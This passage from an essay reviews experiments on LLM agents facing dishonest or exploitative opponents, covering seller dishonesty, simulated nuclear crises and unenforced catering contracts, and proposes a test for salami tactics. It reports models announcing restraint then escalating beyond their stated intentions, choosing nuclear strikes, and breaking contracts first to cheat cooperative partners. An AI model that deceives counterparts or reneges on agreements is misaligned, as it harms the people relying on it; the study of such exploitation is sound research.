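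$$q = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{v}{c} - 1\right).$$

If half the items are good and a good one is worth 1.5 times its price, the buyer breaks even at a dose of one half. A rational buyer who knew the dose would follow every recommendation if it were below one half and buy nothing if it were above. If a good item is worth at least twice its price, following the seller's advice never loses money on average, even if the seller recommends everything. An outsider can therefore calculate each buyer's threshold.

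In games where the calculation favoured buying at any dose of dishonesty, fully dishonest sellers sold 81 per cent of their items and honest ones 61 per cent, about half the increase that rational buyers would have produced. In games where the buyer's calculated threshold was below a full dose, full dishonesty reduced sales by only about 7 percentage points, although rational buyers who knew the dose would have bought nothing. The buyers as a group responded to dishonesty, but many tolerated far more of it than the calculation justified.

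Buyers took several rounds to respond. Across all the games, they bought from a fully dishonest seller 78 per cent of the time in the first round, but only 46 per cent of the time by the sixth, the same rate at which buyers bought from honest sellers. They didn't punish the dishonest seller by buying less from it than from an honest one, so it kept its extra sales from the first few rounds.

Some of these buyers were people rather than language models, and others may have been simple programs, as Galat and Rizoiu's own entries were. The results therefore don't measure the tolerance of any one model.

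Each seller in the main experiment also used the same dose of dishonesty throughout, so none built up to a large lie through small ones. A short follow-up trial came closer to that, comparing Galat and Rizoiu's usual selling rule, which became fully dishonest late in the game, with a new rule that was fully dishonest from the start in some types of game. In the type where buyers could tolerate any dose, sales under the two rules differed by only 1.6 percentage points.

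A seller who waits may therefore do about as well while telling fewer lies. But the whole trial had only about 500 games, only some of which were of this type, and the two sellers differed in their total dishonesty, so this isn't a fair test of whether gradual dishonesty escapes notice.

Rehearsing may also teach a prober less than expected, because opponents in the competition changed over time. In a separate bargaining game, the share of nearly equal offers that the same named opponents accepted fell from 45 to 33 per cent in 18 hours. Galat and Rizoiu best predicted what opponents would accept when they halved the weight of old evidence every four hours. They don't establish why the opponents became tougher. A threshold that a prober measured in the morning might have been wrong by evening, whereas the threshold of a downloaded model stays the same if nobody changes the model.

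Agents do not automatically adapt to each other either. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents announce their intentions before each move. When a group mixed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in pairs, some models treated the announcements as promises and others treated them as empty talk. The models that misread their partners earned less from the first round through the tenth. Because this disadvantage appeared at once instead of building gradually, the study also does not test how agents respond to small steps.

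### A restrained model under attack

Restraint was a disadvantage in a set of simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced, truthfully or not, what it intended to do.

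Payne gave the options numerical levels that the models could not see. Nuclear threats and displays began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and threats of a strategic strike at 850, while all-out nuclear war was 1,000. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the scenario had a deadline.

| GPT-5.2's record | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses against other models | 0 and 4 | 6 and 2 |
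| Median of its highest level in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

In the open-ended games it announced restraint and acted accordingly. Its rivals rated its resolve as highly credible more often than that of either other model, but they believed it would hold back, so they escalated. Claude Sonnet 4 was especially effective at this. It usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, then went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its mid-level moves. Opponents could see this pattern in their records of earlier turns but didn't adjust to it.

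The same reputation for restraint made GPT-5.2 dangerous when a deadline approached. For 18 turns of one game, its threats went further than its actions. Gemini had noted this pattern and expected a conventional attack. On the 19th turn, the last before the deadline, GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign. The simulation included random accidents that could make a move more severe than intended, and one of these turned the campaign into all-out war. An accident also caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out strike, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

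Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, starting with a minimal concession, and no model chose any of them in the 21 games. The mildest move chosen was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Refusing to concede is a firm response to a coercive demand, but it doesn't stop salami tactics, which don't require the defender to agree to anything. GPT-5.2 never conceded a point in the open-ended games and still lost all four, because its rivals kept advancing and it didn't stop them.

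Threats did little to stop opponents. Agents made 268 moves at the nuclear level, and the opponent lowered its own level of escalation after only a quarter of them. GPT-5.2's willingness to strike before a deadline was no better as a deterrent. A low threshold protects a defender only if the prober expects it to be low, and GPT-5.2's rivals didn't know about its willingness to strike until it struck.

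GPT-5.2's behaviour changed strikingly, but the evidence comes from very few games. If its six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, all six would have landed in the eight games with deadlines about 3 per cent of the time. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The safest conclusion is that a model's tolerance can depend heavily on the situation. A prober that had measured GPT-5.2's threshold in open-ended games would have badly misjudged it in games with deadlines.

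Payne's simulation doesn't test small steps separately from large ones. The models usually escalated gradually, passing through intermediate levels before reaching the top, but the moves that beat GPT-5.2 included open nuclear threats. Claude Sonnet 4's median peak was about 850 on the escalation scale. When a defender fails to answer a threat of strategic nuclear attack, the cause is not that the threat was too small to notice.

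### Open betrayal is easier to resist

The most reassuring results come from Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. They tested three more recent models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, on contracts between a customer and a supplier. In the main setting, a caterer delivers meals for five weeks and the customer makes six payments, in alternating weeks. Nothing enforces the contract, so the customer can stop paying or the caterer can stop delivering at any time.

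Sajja and colleagues tested whether the models could defend themselves by pairing them with a program that broke the contract from the start, either never paying or never delivering. They compared each model with a second program that kept its side of the contract until its partner broke it, then stopped immediately. Each row in the table covers 180 combinations of contract and setting.

| Model and role | Games in which it retaliated | Weeks in which it still kept the contract after the breach | Loss compared with stopping at once |
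|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 89.5% | 22.2% | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 99.2% | 0.8% | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer | 100% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, supplier | 100% | 9.9% | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, supplier | 100% | 5.8% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, supplier | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The retaliation rates are high partly because a model counts as having retaliated if it breaks the contract even once after its partner has done so. Claude Opus 5 met this standard in every game as a supplier, but it sometimes kept delivering before it retaliated, and it lost money by waiting. Its average loss was 19.6, whereas a supplier that honours its contracts with an honest customer makes a profit of 49.

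The betrayal was obvious, because the partner delivered or paid nothing from its first obligation onward. Every contract also had a clause that allowed one side to stop for good if the other broke the agreement. The models therefore had a written threshold and a violation far beyond it, so they didn't have to judge how much was too much. An implicit threshold matters when there is no such clause, or when the shortfall is so small that invoking the clause would seem petty.

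Sajja and colleagues recorded each week as either kept or broken, so a delivery one bowl of soup short would count the same as no delivery. But the partner that cheated never tried a one-bowl shortfall, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would end a profitable contract over it. Some contracts permitted shortfalls as long as they didn't occur in two successive delivery weeks. A supplier could have come up short in every other delivery week without breaking these terms, but no scripted partner tried that.

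An agent can score well against open betrayal and still lose heavily to small violations. For example, an agent that ends a contract only when a payment is missing altogether would score 100 per cent on this test, but it would accept payments that were 10 per cent short for as long as the contract lasted.

The models also cheated cooperative partners, breaking the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and role. The highest rate was GPT-5.6 Sol's in the customer role, where it typically withheld the last payment once all the meals had arrived and the supplier had nothing left to withhold.

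The models cheated about as often whether or not their partner would retaliate. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, cheated first in 90 per cent of games with suppliers that would retaliate and 87 per cent of games with suppliers that wouldn't. This is weak evidence about deterrence in general, because the models didn't know which kind of partner they had and no retaliation can follow a missed final payment. Retaliation did make cheating less profitable. Claude Opus 5, playing the supplier, earned an average of 63.2 with customers that never retaliated and 53.9 with those that did.

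Instructions affected cheating more than retaliation did. When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, the cheating rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The models earned less as a result, especially as suppliers. An operator that wants its agent to maximise profit therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out.

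### One large violation or many small ones?

None of these experiments directly tests whether an agent is open to salami tactics, which would require comparing its response to one large violation with its response to the same total taken in slices. The experiments show that language models can lose heavily to an opponent that searches for a weakness, and that several models reliably retaliate against total betrayal. Both findings are consistent with almost any response to a violation of 5 or 10 per cent.

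The findings also concern models that have since been superseded. Three of the experiments used GPT-5.2, and Payne's also used Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Sajja and colleagues used later models from the same three companies, and by December 2026 all three had released still newer ones. Of the openly available models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 have been followed by Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, which Liu tested. Newer models may well be harder to exploit, but nobody can assume so without measuring their thresholds.

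A suitable test would need only small changes to existing ones. Suppose a customer owes a supplier six payments of $30. In the first version of the game, the customer skips the third payment and makes the other five in full. In the second, it pays $25 each time. In the third, it makes the first payment in full and then underpays by $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10. If the supplier never responds, it is owed $30 at the end of all three versions.

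The researchers would give the same agent the same contract in each version, as Liu does with different bargaining tactics, and record how much the customer has withheld by the time the agent retaliates. If the agent retaliates over the skipped payment but not the other shortfalls, it is vulnerable to small steps. Comparing the second and third versions would show whether a gradually increasing shortfall is harder to resist than a constant one. With 180 contracts for each version, as in the experiment by Sajja and colleagues, the researchers could easily detect a fall in the retaliation rate from 90 to 70 per cent.
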